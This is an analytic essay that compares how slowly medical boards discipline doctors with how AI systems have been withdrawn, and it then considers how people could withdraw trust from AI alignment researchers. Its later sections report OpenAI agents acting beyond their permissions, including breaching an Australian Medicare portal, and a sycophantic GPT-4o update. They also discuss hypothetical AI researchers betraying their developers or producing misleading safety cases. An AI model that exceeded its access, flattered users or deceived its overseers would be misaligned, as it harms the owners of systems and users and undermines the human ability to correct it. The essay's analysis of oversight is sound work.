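Boards usually blame delays on a shortage of staff, and Georgia's has a good case. According to *Georgia Composite Medical Board*, a November 2020 performance audit by the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, the board sent about $6.7 million in fees to the state treasury in fiscal 2019. The state gave it $2.1 million the next year, or 31 cents for each dollar. The board then lost its operations director, its legal services officer and one of its six investigators to budget cuts.

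Georgia's medical board relied on one contract medical director and an assistant to read patients' records. Most of their summaries in the auditors' sample restated the complaint or pointed to a concern without judging the quality of care. The six states that the auditors compared with Georgia all had pools of medical consultants for cases outside their staff's expertise. Georgia's board closed about 1,050 cases in fiscal 2020 and publicly disciplined doctors in 18 of them.

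The board wasn't especially slow on average. Cases that ended without formal discipline took a median of 5.6 months, just within the 180 days that Arizona's auditors allow, though a board can close cases quickly by not examining them closely. The serious cases took longer, and 10 of the 18 public disciplinary actions took more than a year. Complaints about prescribing took a median of 12.2 months, and one took eight years.

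Delay can end a case in Georgia, where licenses last two years and the board cannot discipline a doctor whose license has lapsed. In January 2019 the board learned that another state had revoked a doctor's license for incompetence and gross negligence. A second state suspended the same doctor almost immediately. Georgia's board started asking for documents in February and recommended discipline in June, but the doctor's Georgia license lapsed before the board acted. The board closed the case in December.

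More staff would have shortened only some of these delays. The auditors read the files of 71 complaints that had taken more than six months and found that the delays usually came from doctors who were slow to send records or from outside agencies such as the police. In other cases the board was slow to open the investigation or ask for records.

The board has since grown from about 30 positions to 44. Teegardin and colleagues counted 28 disciplinary orders against doctors in 2023, 31 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. The increase is probably too large to be due to chance, and it fits the board's claim that staffing matters. But the number of doctors the board sanctioned for substandard care hardly changed, at two, three and three. Those cases need medical experts, and lawmakers approved a new medical director only this year. They turned down most of a request for 27 new positions, even though the board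 calculated that it could pay for them by keeping more of its fees.

Comparing three state boards suggests that more funding does more to increase discipline than to speed it up. Georgia's board spent about $56 per licensee in fiscal 2020, counting the other professions it oversees. Arizona's spent about $200 in fiscal 2025, and California's took in about $630 per active license. California's rate of serious discipline was three times Georgia's in 2021–2023, yet its full cases take three years. Three boards are too few to establish a pattern, and their budgets cover different work.

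### Avoidable waiting in Arizona

Money explains the Arizona board's delays less well. The Arizona Auditor General's *A Performance Audit and Sunset Review of the Arizona Medical Board* (August 2026), conducted by the accounting firm Walker & Armstrong, covers 625 complaints that the board closed in fiscal 2024. Of these, 487 (78 percent) had taken more than 180 days, and the slowest took 1,653. At the end of that year, another 742 complaints were still open after more than 180 days, one of them after more than seven years.

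In one case, a patient complained that a doctor had performed an unnecessary procedure without consent. Almost nine months later, the board received a second complaint about the same doctor, and two more followed during the investigation. The board substantiated the allegations and put the doctor on probation with restrictions 1,141 days after the first complaint. The delays also hurt doctors who had done nothing wrong. The board took 1,101 days to dismiss a complaint against a doctor whose care it found acceptable.

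To find out where the time went, the auditors examined 20 complaints in detail. Each of these averages covers only six or seven of them:

- Staff took 76 days to send the doctor a first request for information.
- It took 82 days to find an outside medical consultant who would accept the case. Staff asked one consultant at a time and waited for an answer before trying another, to keep on good terms with them.
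- Records that the board had subpoenaed took 118 days to arrive. The board never asked a court to enforce a subpoena.
- After a dismissal, staff took 83 days to send the letter saying so.

The averages can't be added because they come from different sets of complaints. But a board that spends 76 days on its first request has used more than 40 percent of its 180 days before the doctor has answered. Sending a letter about a finished case takes no expertise and little money.

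The board's directors blamed a shortage of staff. The auditors replied that the directors had never analyzed the workload or filled their vacancies; 53 of 63.5 positions were filled in February 2026. The auditors estimated that moving 15 other employees into investigations could have closed 705 more complaints in a year, or 47 per person. But at that rate the board must have had only 13 or 14 investigators, so the move would have more than doubled the team. The estimate supports the directors' complaint more than the auditors seem to have realized.

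The state also moved $9.3 million of the board's $11 million reserve into the general fund. The transfer can't have caused delays that auditors had been reporting since 1981, but it leaves the board less money to fix them.

The Arizona Medical Board (2026) accepted the findings but disputed the 180-day benchmark. It had about 5,900 licensees in 1981 and now has more than 35,000. Growth is a weak excuse, because new licensees also pay fees. The board's investigations of doctors have averaged 279 days in recent years, and it said it would consider a target that better reflects its own averages. Such a target would make the current delays acceptable by definition.

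The board gave better answers on two other points. Licensing staff would need a legally required certificate to work as investigators, and moving them might slow licensing, which meets its deadlines more than 98 percent of the time. Enforcing a subpoena takes a motion, usually a hearing and sometimes an appeal, so the board proposed to do this only when the records matter enough. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the board hadn't tried enforcing one in any of the six cases.

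The board now plans to give consultants two weeks to accept or decline a case, and to report on delays at its regular meetings from October 2026. Arizona's separate osteopathic board has a similar problem. The Arizona Auditor General's *18-Month Follow-Up of Sunset Review Report 24-112* (2026) found that the osteopathic board was still missing the 180-day limit a year and a half after its own audit, and recommended that the board find out why.

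### Doctors judging doctors

Critics often say that boards are lenient because doctors run them. McIntosh and colleagues cite research linking more severe discipline to adequate money and staff, independence from state government, and board members who aren't doctors. These are correlations, and a state that puts more members of the public on its board may also care more about patient safety and fund the board better.

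Georgia fits the pattern. In 2020, its board had two public members out of 16, a smaller share than on 60 of the 68 other boards, and its rate of serious discipline is the second lowest in the country. California fits less well. Nearly half of its board members are from the public, but its rate in 2021–2023 was slightly below the national average. California's higher standard of proof may explain some of this, and the ranking probably undercounts the state's removals.

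There is better evidence that some doctors are too ready to believe their colleagues. The head of the Texas board doubted that Duntsch could be so unskilled, and the medical adviser who reviewed Shipman's records couldn't imagine him as a murderer. *Learning from Leading Peers* draws on interviews with people from seven boards in the United States and its territories. One interviewee recalled a panel that didn't find patients credible enough to "take action against one of their own fellow doctors".

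In Georgia, the auditors found that the board had not disciplined a doctor for breaking prescribing rules and falsifying records to hide it, because he had entered addiction treatment. The board's leaders said they can sometimes protect the public without formal discipline. They may be right when a doctor recovers, but this doctor's falsified records are a reason to distrust him.

Still, doctors gave most of the early warnings about Duntsch and Paterson, so the profession does not always protect its members. More public members would probably make boards harsher, but not necessarily more accurate. Most people surveyed after Bawa-Garba's case were harsher than the Court of Appeal.

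### Proof, settlements and lawsuits

A high standard of proof isn't the main obstacle to discipline, and it can't explain the large differences between states. Georgia's board needs only a preponderance of the evidence but rarely disciplines anyone. Texas uses the same standard, and its board took about a year to suspend Duntsch. Arizona uses the higher standard for most violations, yet it ranked 11th for serious discipline in 2021–2023. The standard can still decide a case that rests on one patient's word, as in Washington.

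Whether a board can discipline a doctor depends heavily on how its lawyers apply the standard. Georgia's auditors point out that a board may struggle to impose discipline, even when its members want to, if its lawyers set a high threshold for taking a case. Something similar happened in Texas, where the board's lawyers would not agree to suspend Duntsch during the investigation. An Arizona board member told that state's auditors that lawyers caused most of the delays, but the delays the auditors measured were mostly in staff work.

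Failed settlement talks delay discipline. Washington's commission offered Mulholland a settlement in May 2024 and charged him 11 months later. But a settlement can be quick, as when Duntsch agreed to revocation less than six months after his suspension. We can't tell from individual cases like these whether bargaining saves time overall. Bargaining can also lead to milder penalties. The Texas board let the neurologist Philip Leonard keep his license partly to avoid an expensive appeal.

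Accounts of both the Duntsch and Paterson cases mention a fear of being sued. There is little direct evidence of it, but the incentive is real, because a suspended surgeon can sue over lost income right away, while the patients he would have injured next don't know they were at risk. Waiting also has legal risks, as the Texas board learned when it prosecuted an ophthalmologist 13 years late.

### Hospitals that don't report

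Hospitals may keep quiet to avoid a lawsuit or a scandal, and some states' laws have let them. In 2020, Georgia required only malpractice insurers and doctors themselves to report to its medical board. Sixty-five of the 68 other boards could require reports from more sources, usually including hospitals, and 38 could fine those who failed to report. Georgia board members told the auditors that a hospital system had known of sexual misconduct and not reported it to the board. Georgia's nursing board had pushed for reporting rules after nurses who had lost their jobs for egregious violations found work elsewhere without its knowledge.

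A duty to report doesn't guarantee that hospitals will report. Baylor probably had such a duty when it let Duntsch resign. A vague duty can also flood a board with trivial reports, and some states told the auditors that hospitals had reported employees for habitual lateness. Public Citizen's counts suggest that boards often do nothing even when hospitals do report. Hospitals' failure to report is therefore a good explanation for why boards never receive some warnings, but it doesn't explain why they are slow to act on the ones they get.

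### Doctors who cross borders

The surgeon Jayant Patel escaped his record by moving to another country. In 2000 Oregon's board barred him from operating on the liver and pancreas and required him to get a second opinion before other complicated surgery. He gave up his New York license the following year. In 2003 he applied to work in Bundaberg, a town in Queensland, Australia, where the public hospital had trouble finding surgeons, and he did not disclose the restrictions. The certificate from Oregon noted a public order on file and referred to an attachment, which was missing. Queensland's medical board registered him without asking for it, and the hospital soon made him its director of surgery.

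Toni Hoffman, a nurse at the hospital, complained about Patel repeatedly. In April 2005 a newspaper reporter searched for Patel's name online and found the Oregon order. A jury convicted Patel of manslaughter in 2010, but Australia's High Court quashed the convictions in 2012. He later pleaded guilty to fraud for concealing his record.

The information that would have kept Patel out was public, and the Queensland board had a document pointing to it. A shared database or a phone call to Oregon would have helped. The shortage of surgeons may explain why nobody was keen to look harder. Dallas Medical Center was also short of spine surgeons when it let Duntsch operate before it had finished checking his references. In both cases the shortage affected hiring. There is much less evidence that regulators spare dangerous doctors because patients would have no other doctor. Georgia's auditors mention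 the loss of access to doctors only as a risk of being too strict.

Within the United States, boards often know that another state has disciplined a doctor and still don't act. After another state issued an emergency suspension to a doctor for mental impairment from severe alcohol use, Georgia's board let the doctor practice for years, until it received more complaints. Teegardin and colleagues describe a dermatologist whose surgery disfigured a 13-year-old boy in Georgia. North Carolina's board disciplined him over the operation, and Tennessee had reprimanded him in an earlier case, but his Georgia record was clean as of June 2026.

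### What boards say would help

McIntosh and colleagues asked 40 people from about half of the country's medical boards how to deal with the worst offenders. The panel included doctors, lawyers, public members and executive staff. The researchers used the Delphi method, which seeks agreement through repeated surveys. The panel agreed on 56 recommendations, and the researchers picked 11 that most boards could adopt without a new law.

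One of the 11 ideas is to put a wider range of people on boards, including more members of the public. Governors usually make the appointments, so a board can do little except suggest candidates and hire a wider range of staff. Others are to explain on the board's website how to complain about a doctor, and to publish examples of discipline as a warning to other doctors. These seem sensible, but the panel of people who run boards rated each idea's importance, and their agreement isn't evidence that an idea works.

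The 2025 interviews for *Learning from Leading Peers* went a step further by choosing seven boards that had recently changed their policies. All seven people interviewed emphasized having enough staff, using data and preparing for opposition. Some had more specific advice:

- One board wrote a definition of sexual misconduct into its rules, so it no longer needs an expert witness to explain why the conduct was wrong.
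- Another has a lawyer and a member of its medical staff review every case, and they meet monthly to discuss the ones they disagree about.
- A third pulled all its past files on sexual misconduct to check its own decisions.

The first of these changes could remove a slow and expensive step, but only for conduct that a rule can describe. It wouldn't help with a surgeon like Duntsch, whose offense was doing permitted operations terribly. None of the seven boards discussed unnecessary procedures done for profit, which was much of what Paterson did, though five discussed policies on sexual abuse and four on the prescribing of controlled drugs. The researchers suspect that boards may be setting their priorities in response to whichever scandals get the most attention.

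The interviews didn't measure whether any of the new policies worked. The seven boards were spread almost evenly across the range of discipline rates, so boards with such policies were not obviously stricter than others. This is very weak evidence either way, because there were only seven boards and the policies were recent.

Getting boards to adopt the recommendations has been hard. *Empowering Change* (2026) evaluated a 75-minute workshop at the Federation of State Medical Boards' 2024 meeting, where more than 100 people planned how to introduce a new policy. Only 19 answered a survey five months later. Five said their boards had adopted at least one recommendation, and five said their boards had no plans to adopt any. People who had made progress were probably more likely to reply, so the true share of adopters may be lower. Even right after the workshop, only 43 percent of respondents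 felt confident that their board could overcome the obstacles.

Official audits don't guarantee change either. *Georgia Composite Medical Board* (2023), the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' follow-up to the 2020 audit, found that the board had taken some steps but needed to do more. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that few of the recommended fixes were fully in place.

### Which reforms have measured effects

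Few do. The longest series of measurements comes from Arizona, where auditors have returned to the same board six times.

| Audit | Complaints that auditors measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Received from January 1979 to June 1980 | 23% took more than 180 days |
| 1994 | Resolved in fiscal 1992–1994 | Average of 1,159 days for malpractice and 355 for the rest |
| 1998 | 52 non-malpractice complaints closed in fiscal 1997 | Average of 200 days |
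| 2011 | Needed board action, fiscal 2010 | 76% took more than 180 days |
| 2017 | Received in 2016 | 24% took more than 180 days to resolve; about another 12% were still open after 180 days |
| 2026 | Closed in fiscal 2024 | 78% took more than 180 days |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the auditors chose different complaints each time. The best sign of progress is the fall from 355 days to 200 in the 1990s, after the board began ranking complaints by priority and working through its backlog, but the improvement did not last. The Arizona Auditor General confirmed that the board had carried out the recommendations of both the 2011 and 2017 audits, yet most complaints were late again by 2024. A list of adopted policies is therefore poor evidence of improvement.

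The GMC's trial of early expert advice ended two thirds of the cases early, but that doesn't show whether the experts cleared anyone they should have stopped.

The evidence that more money, more independence and more public members make boards faster or stricter is only correlational. The evidence for specialist teams, public education, staff training and wider duties to report is the opinion of people who know boards well.

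Some changes hardly need a trial, though. A board will usually find a reviewer sooner if it asks three consultants at once instead of one at a time, and it can send a dismissal letter the same week.

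## What happened when AI systems in use were withdrawn or restricted

Medical boards are slow partly because several of their steps exist to protect the doctor, who has a career to lose and a right to answer the charges. An AI system has neither, so the company that runs it can in principle switch it off the same day. Companies and governments have withdrawn widely used AI systems, sometimes that quickly, but replacing the systems and getting users to accept the change was harder than switching them off.

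### A flattering update, gone in three days

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company recognized this behavior as a possible risk to mental health. It began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

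Withdrawing the update took away nothing that people relied on, because the earlier version still existed and users had had only a few days to get used to the new one. OpenAI had also concluded that the update was faulty, so it had no reason to defend it.

But users are poor at reporting this kind of fault, although they would quickly complain about an update that insulted them. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so their ratings can reward flattery instead of exposing it.

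### The model that users wanted back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested so strongly that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move their work, particularly creative work, to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's manner.

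The Decoder describes that manner as people-pleasing, and some users had grown attached to the model. OpenAI had rolled back a stronger form of the same trait in April, and the milder form probably helped to bring the whole model back in August. Harold Shipman's popularity protected him in a similar way. Because users may protest out of affection, protest is a bad guide to whether a withdrawal was a mistake. Their affection isn't evidence that the model did any harm, though, and most of the protesters may simply have found it useful.

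In August, OpenAI was replacing an old product, not removing a dangerous one, and it had little to lose by reversing its decision. It might have refused if it had thought the model was unsafe. The episode doesn't show whether it would have, but it does show that users can get a withdrawal reversed when the company has no strong reason to insist on it.

OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. It announced the withdrawal on January 29, 2026, and removed the model on February 13. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this was probably hundreds of thousands of people. If the 0.1 percent counts all users, the share was higher among those who could choose the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

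OpenAI in effect waited about six months between the two attempts for people to gradually stop using the product. Waiting is considerate when retiring a product, but it would be a bad way to withdraw a dangerous system, because the date would depend on when users were ready.

Even the retirement of GPT-4o was partial. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that developers can still use the model through the company's API, which lets other companies build it into their own products. This is comparable to a doctor losing privileges at one very large hospital but keeping their medical license.

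### The order against Claude

In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, a model made by Anthropic. The order arose from a policy dispute rather than a finding that the model was unsafe, so it is evidence only about the drawbacks of removing a model.

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was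 not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

The department held that the military, not a supplier, decides how to conduct lawful operations. At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree.

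That afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to defense.

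### Hours for some agencies, seven months for the Pentagon

Several civilian agencies cut off access almost at once. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, suspended Claude on its shared AI service the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it just as quickly, and it was gone from the Treasury's systems within a week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on March 2 it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Agencies would benefit more from doing this before anyone orders a withdrawal.

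Eight of the agencies later argued in court that they had merely been choosing among optional AI models. The judge rejected this as a legal defense, but switching may well have been easy for them, since an office that uses a chatbot to draft memos can start using a different one the next day.

The Pentagon couldn't do that. Ma (2026) reported on the day of the order that it got six months because Anthropic was one of the few AI companies with permission to work in classified settings. PBS added that the technology was already built into military platforms. Claude had been the first AI model approved for classified networks. Some of its military users thought six months was far too short, and warned in March that replacing it might take a year and a half, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026).

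The deadline then moved twice. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* made public a March 6 memo that gave commanders 180 days. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second, nearly identical memo, dated April 2, that restarted the 180 days.

| Deadline or event | Date in 2026 | Days after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Six months from the order | August 27 | 181 |
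| 180 days from the first memo | September 2 | 187 |
| 180 days from the second memo | September 29 | 214 |
| The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | October 5 | 220 |

The last date comes from *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean article that relays the BBC's report. It attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude, which is plausible, but the lawsuits may explain part of it. The second memo came a week after a court had blocked the order, and it dropped the first memo's description of Anthropic as an unacceptable risk. The BBC's report came 39 days after the original deadline. The extension accounts for 33 of those days, and the time past the new deadline accounts for at most six.

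Seven months is much less than the 18 months that users had warned of. They may have exaggerated because they liked the tool. They may also have been estimating how long it would take to replace everything the system did, which an office doesn't have to finish before it stops using the system. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that officials had fast-tracked the migration and were deploying other companies' models, adapted for military use.

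The military kept using Claude in the meantime to sort and analyze intelligence in Maven, a data platform run by Palantir. The war on Iran began the day after the order, so the government was depending in wartime on a supplier it had just declared untrustworthy. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. Anthropic had already offered to help with the move to another supplier, which made the phase-out easier than it might have been. A supplier that wanted to make itself hard to remove could have obstructed the move.

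A shortage of surgeons probably helped Duntsch and Patel get hired. A shortage of alternatives similarly slowed the Pentagon's removal of Claude, because the department could drop it only as fast as it could clear and install other models for classified work.

### What stays behind

After a model is withdrawn, the work people did with it remains in use. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that the order had thrown "workflows into disarray". Their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude's help. An agency can check whether a program still sends requests to a model, but finding every piece of code or analysis the model contributed to is much harder, particularly after someone has edited it.

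When a model is withdrawn over a policy dispute, its earlier work is hardly a concern, because nobody claimed that the work was bad. If an agency withdrew a model because its work was unreliable, the earlier work would be the main problem. The agency would have to find that work, as the hospitals that employed Ian Paterson had to find his past patients. That search took the hospitals years longer than stopping him did.

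How a model is installed also determines who can withdraw it. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o for everyone because it runs ChatGPT itself. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude on the Defense Department's systems, or see what the department asks it. This was good evidence against the fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. It also means that if the model turned out to be dangerous, Anthropic could not stop it there and would probably be among the last to find out.

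### Two courts and two answers

The company that sells an AI system may have a right to a hearing, even though the system itself has none. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, ten days after the order. Hospitals feared the same kind of lawsuit from surgeons. Anthropic expected the government's measures to cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if they stood.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 while the case continued, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The written case against Anthropic was a four-page memo dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The law required the government to consider milder measures, but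 nothing in its record showed which ones it had considered. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result in a parallel case about a different supply chain law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorized, according to *Federal court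 says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

Much of the disagreement is about how strong the evidence must be before the government may act on distrust. Judge Lin wanted some concrete reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The appeals court left it to the defense secretary to weigh such risks. Setting a medical board's standard of proof involves much the same choice. Neither court doubted that the department may buy from someone else.

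On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that, judging by its past decisions, the court would probably rehear it. For now, the designation stands and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. In California, Judge Lin ruled against every agency in the case that had acted on the president's wider order. She found a permanent injunction justified and left its terms to a separate order. The agencies can still choose another model for ordinary reasons.

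Anthropic won an injunction in California, but the order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the removal went ahead. One of Anthropic's business partners had already moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. A supplier that wins in court may already have lost customers, whereas a doctor who wins an appeal gets a license back, as Hadiza Bawa-Garba did after her suspension.

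The government still wanted Anthropic's products, however. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a newer model that is useful for finding weaknesses in software. According to news reports cited in the ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it. Pressure to let a system back in can begin within weeks if the system is good enough.

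### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare breach

The people who withdrew GPT-4o and Claude did so openly and knew what they objected to. Restricting a system for conduct that nobody has noticed is harder. OpenAI has published cases in which its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, did things they had no permission to do. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports 19 such cases by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June.

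The best-documented case is from Australia, where on June 18 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to four government systems, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The timeline below comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays OpenAI's account and reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
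|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent gains access | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the breach | About 58 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments | 84 |
| September 11 | Agency staff read the email | 85 |
| September 15 | The agency tells Australia's signals intelligence service | 89 |
| September 22 | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

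About two thirds of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. The company found out only because another incident, involving the AI company Hugging Face in July, led it to review earlier training and testing. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) called the breach the latest of several incidents that OpenAI had not known about for months.

As in Shipman's case, the evidence existed but nobody was looking at it, though this failure did much less harm. Unlike the British authorities, OpenAI had records of its agents' actions that it could search once it had a reason to.

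OpenAI chose to wait the remaining 26 days or so because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a full account. It has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The wait was not long by medical standards, since an American hospital has 30 days to report a doctor whose privileges it has restricted. But the owner of a breached system can't check for damage or fix the weakness until somebody tells it about the breach, so a two-line warning in August would have been more useful to Australia than a full account in September.

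OpenAI also sent its warning to the wrong place, emailing five paragraphs to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the breach. The agency was slow as well, taking 12 days from receiving the email to ask its first question. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) drew on emails and texts that showed delays and worry within the government.

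*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the breach led to cybersecurity investigations. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

For those first eight weeks, nobody could have restricted the agent in response to the breach, whatever powers they had. That delay is much shorter than the seven years Paterson's colleagues worried about him before anyone complained to the GMC. But a surgeon treats one patient at a time, while a company can run many copies of an agent at once, so the agent can do far more work than a surgeon during the same delay.

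The count of 19 doesn't measure how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because it includes only the cases the company found and published, with no total number of tasks to compare them with. It also doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are worse than its competitors'. A company that searches its old records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, just as a state whose hospitals report their surgeons will seem to have worse surgeons. Public anger at the company that discloses the most could lead the others to search less.

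## What a credible power to withdraw trust from AI researchers would need

Some AI safety researchers want AI systems to do the research meant to make AI safe, a far more sensitive job than drafting memos or sorting intelligence. Much of this work is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. The systems would first do the research under supervision and later judge it too. People would extend more trust to them as good evidence came in, and withdraw it if the evidence turned bad.

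*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the usual plan for automating alignment research. Developers use each generation of AI agents to help build a safety case, an argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to use, for the next generation. Each generation therefore helps decide whether people should trust its successor. Developers automate more of the research each time, and hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform humans at every relevant task.

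### What the proposals assume about turning back

Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025) presents replacing human safety researchers with AI agents as the field's main goal. Humans would then be obsolete as researchers, and the agents would take on the harder problem of aligning systems much more capable than themselves.

Clymer discusses a population of AI simulations of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known safety researcher. The simulations would go wrong in slightly different ways, so they might notice and fix each other's faults. One of them might still plan to behave well on six-month tasks and turn on its developers once they asked it to build its successor. Clymer thinks people might be able to detect that plan, and that detecting it is at least easier than making an AI reliable in conditions very different from its tests.

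The argument relies more on finding the fault before the handover than on taking the job back afterward. That seems right, because people who had become obsolete as researchers would be badly placed to judge when to do that.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), keeps humans involved for longer. His first target is AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which he distinguishes from a "hand-off", where humans no longer play a meaningful role in checking the work. In one arrangement he describes, the automated research runs ahead while humans evaluate it and step in only when they find a problem. Medical boards work similarly, since a licensed doctor practices freely until somebody complains.

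Carlsmith allows that some mistakes may be irreversible. If an AI system's error ruins an attempt to build a more capable model, the company loses some time and money and tries again, but an error in a safety case may lead the company to release a dangerous system and get no second try. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that progress in capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, while people have to rely on their own faulty judgment to assess alignment.

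*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, is more pessimistic. It argues that AI researchers could produce compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if none of them was trying to deceive, because alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. This is a serious problem for anyone who plans to withdraw trust later, because there would be no bad intent to detect and the assessment would look like a reason to extend more trust.

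### How much work is exposed

The work exposed to error is everything a doctor or an AI system does between going wrong and stopping:

exposed work = rate of work × (time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out)

Suppose a surgeon performs four operations a week. Colleagues take 26 weeks to notice a problem and complain, the decision takes 162 weeks, and the hospital needs two more weeks to cancel the remaining operations. The 162 weeks is California's average for cases that go through both the medical board and the Attorney General, and the other numbers are invented.

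The AI team is 100 copies of one model, each finishing two experiments a day. Its managers take seven days to decide and one day to switch it off. These numbers are also invented. The 58 days to notice is roughly how long OpenAI took to discover its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. The 220 days in the last row run from the order to stop using Claude to the BBC's report that the Pentagon had stopped.

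| Case | Rate | Notice | Decide | Carry out | Exposed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, full board case | 4 operations a week | 26 weeks | 162 weeks | 2 weeks | 760 operations |
| Surgeon, suspended after 8 weeks | 4 operations a week | 26 weeks | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | 144 operations |
| AI team, easy to replace | 200 experiments a day | 58 days | 7 days | 1 day | 13,200 experiments |
| AI team, hard to replace | 200 experiments a day | 58 days | 7 days | 220 days | 57,000 experiments |

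The decision takes most of the time in the surgeon's case, so an early suspension prevents most of the exposure. Nearly all of the exposure from the easily replaced AI team happens before anyone notices the problem. An instant off switch would prevent only 200 of the team's 13,200 experiments, while noticing twice as fast would prevent 5,800. People would have to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the team within 3.8 days to expose no more work than the surgeon did in the full board case.

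Experiments differ from surgical operations, and most of the exposed work may be sound. The figure measures how much work someone would have to recheck.

The exposed work would be larger if the team were speeding up. If output doubles every *d* days and the total delay is *T* days, the exposed work is the starting rate × (*d* ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*d*) − 1). With a doubling time of three months, the easily replaced team exposes about 17,000 experiments instead of 13,200. The hard-to-replace team exposes about 204,000 instead of 57,000, because the longer delay leaves more time for growth.

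Most of the requirements for a credible withdrawal shorten one of the three delays, and each has a medical failure behind it.

| Requirement | What it improves | Medical finding behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers fixed in advance | Time to decide | Texas waited for a pattern of harm while Duntsch kept operating |
| A reviewer independent of the developer | Time to notice | Paterson's own nurse audited him |
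| Restriction before proof | Time to decide | California's full cases take three years, and most doctors keep practicing meanwhile |
| A record that follows a model into its successors | Time to notice | Duntsch and Patel found new hospitals that did not know their records |
| A maintained fallback | Time to carry out | Hospitals short of surgeons hired Duntsch and Patel without full checks |
| Re-examination of past work | Damage already done | The search for Paterson's patients took years and missed some |
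| Protection for honest error reports | Time to notice | Some doctors stopped writing reflections after Bawa-Garba's case |

### Would anyone notice?

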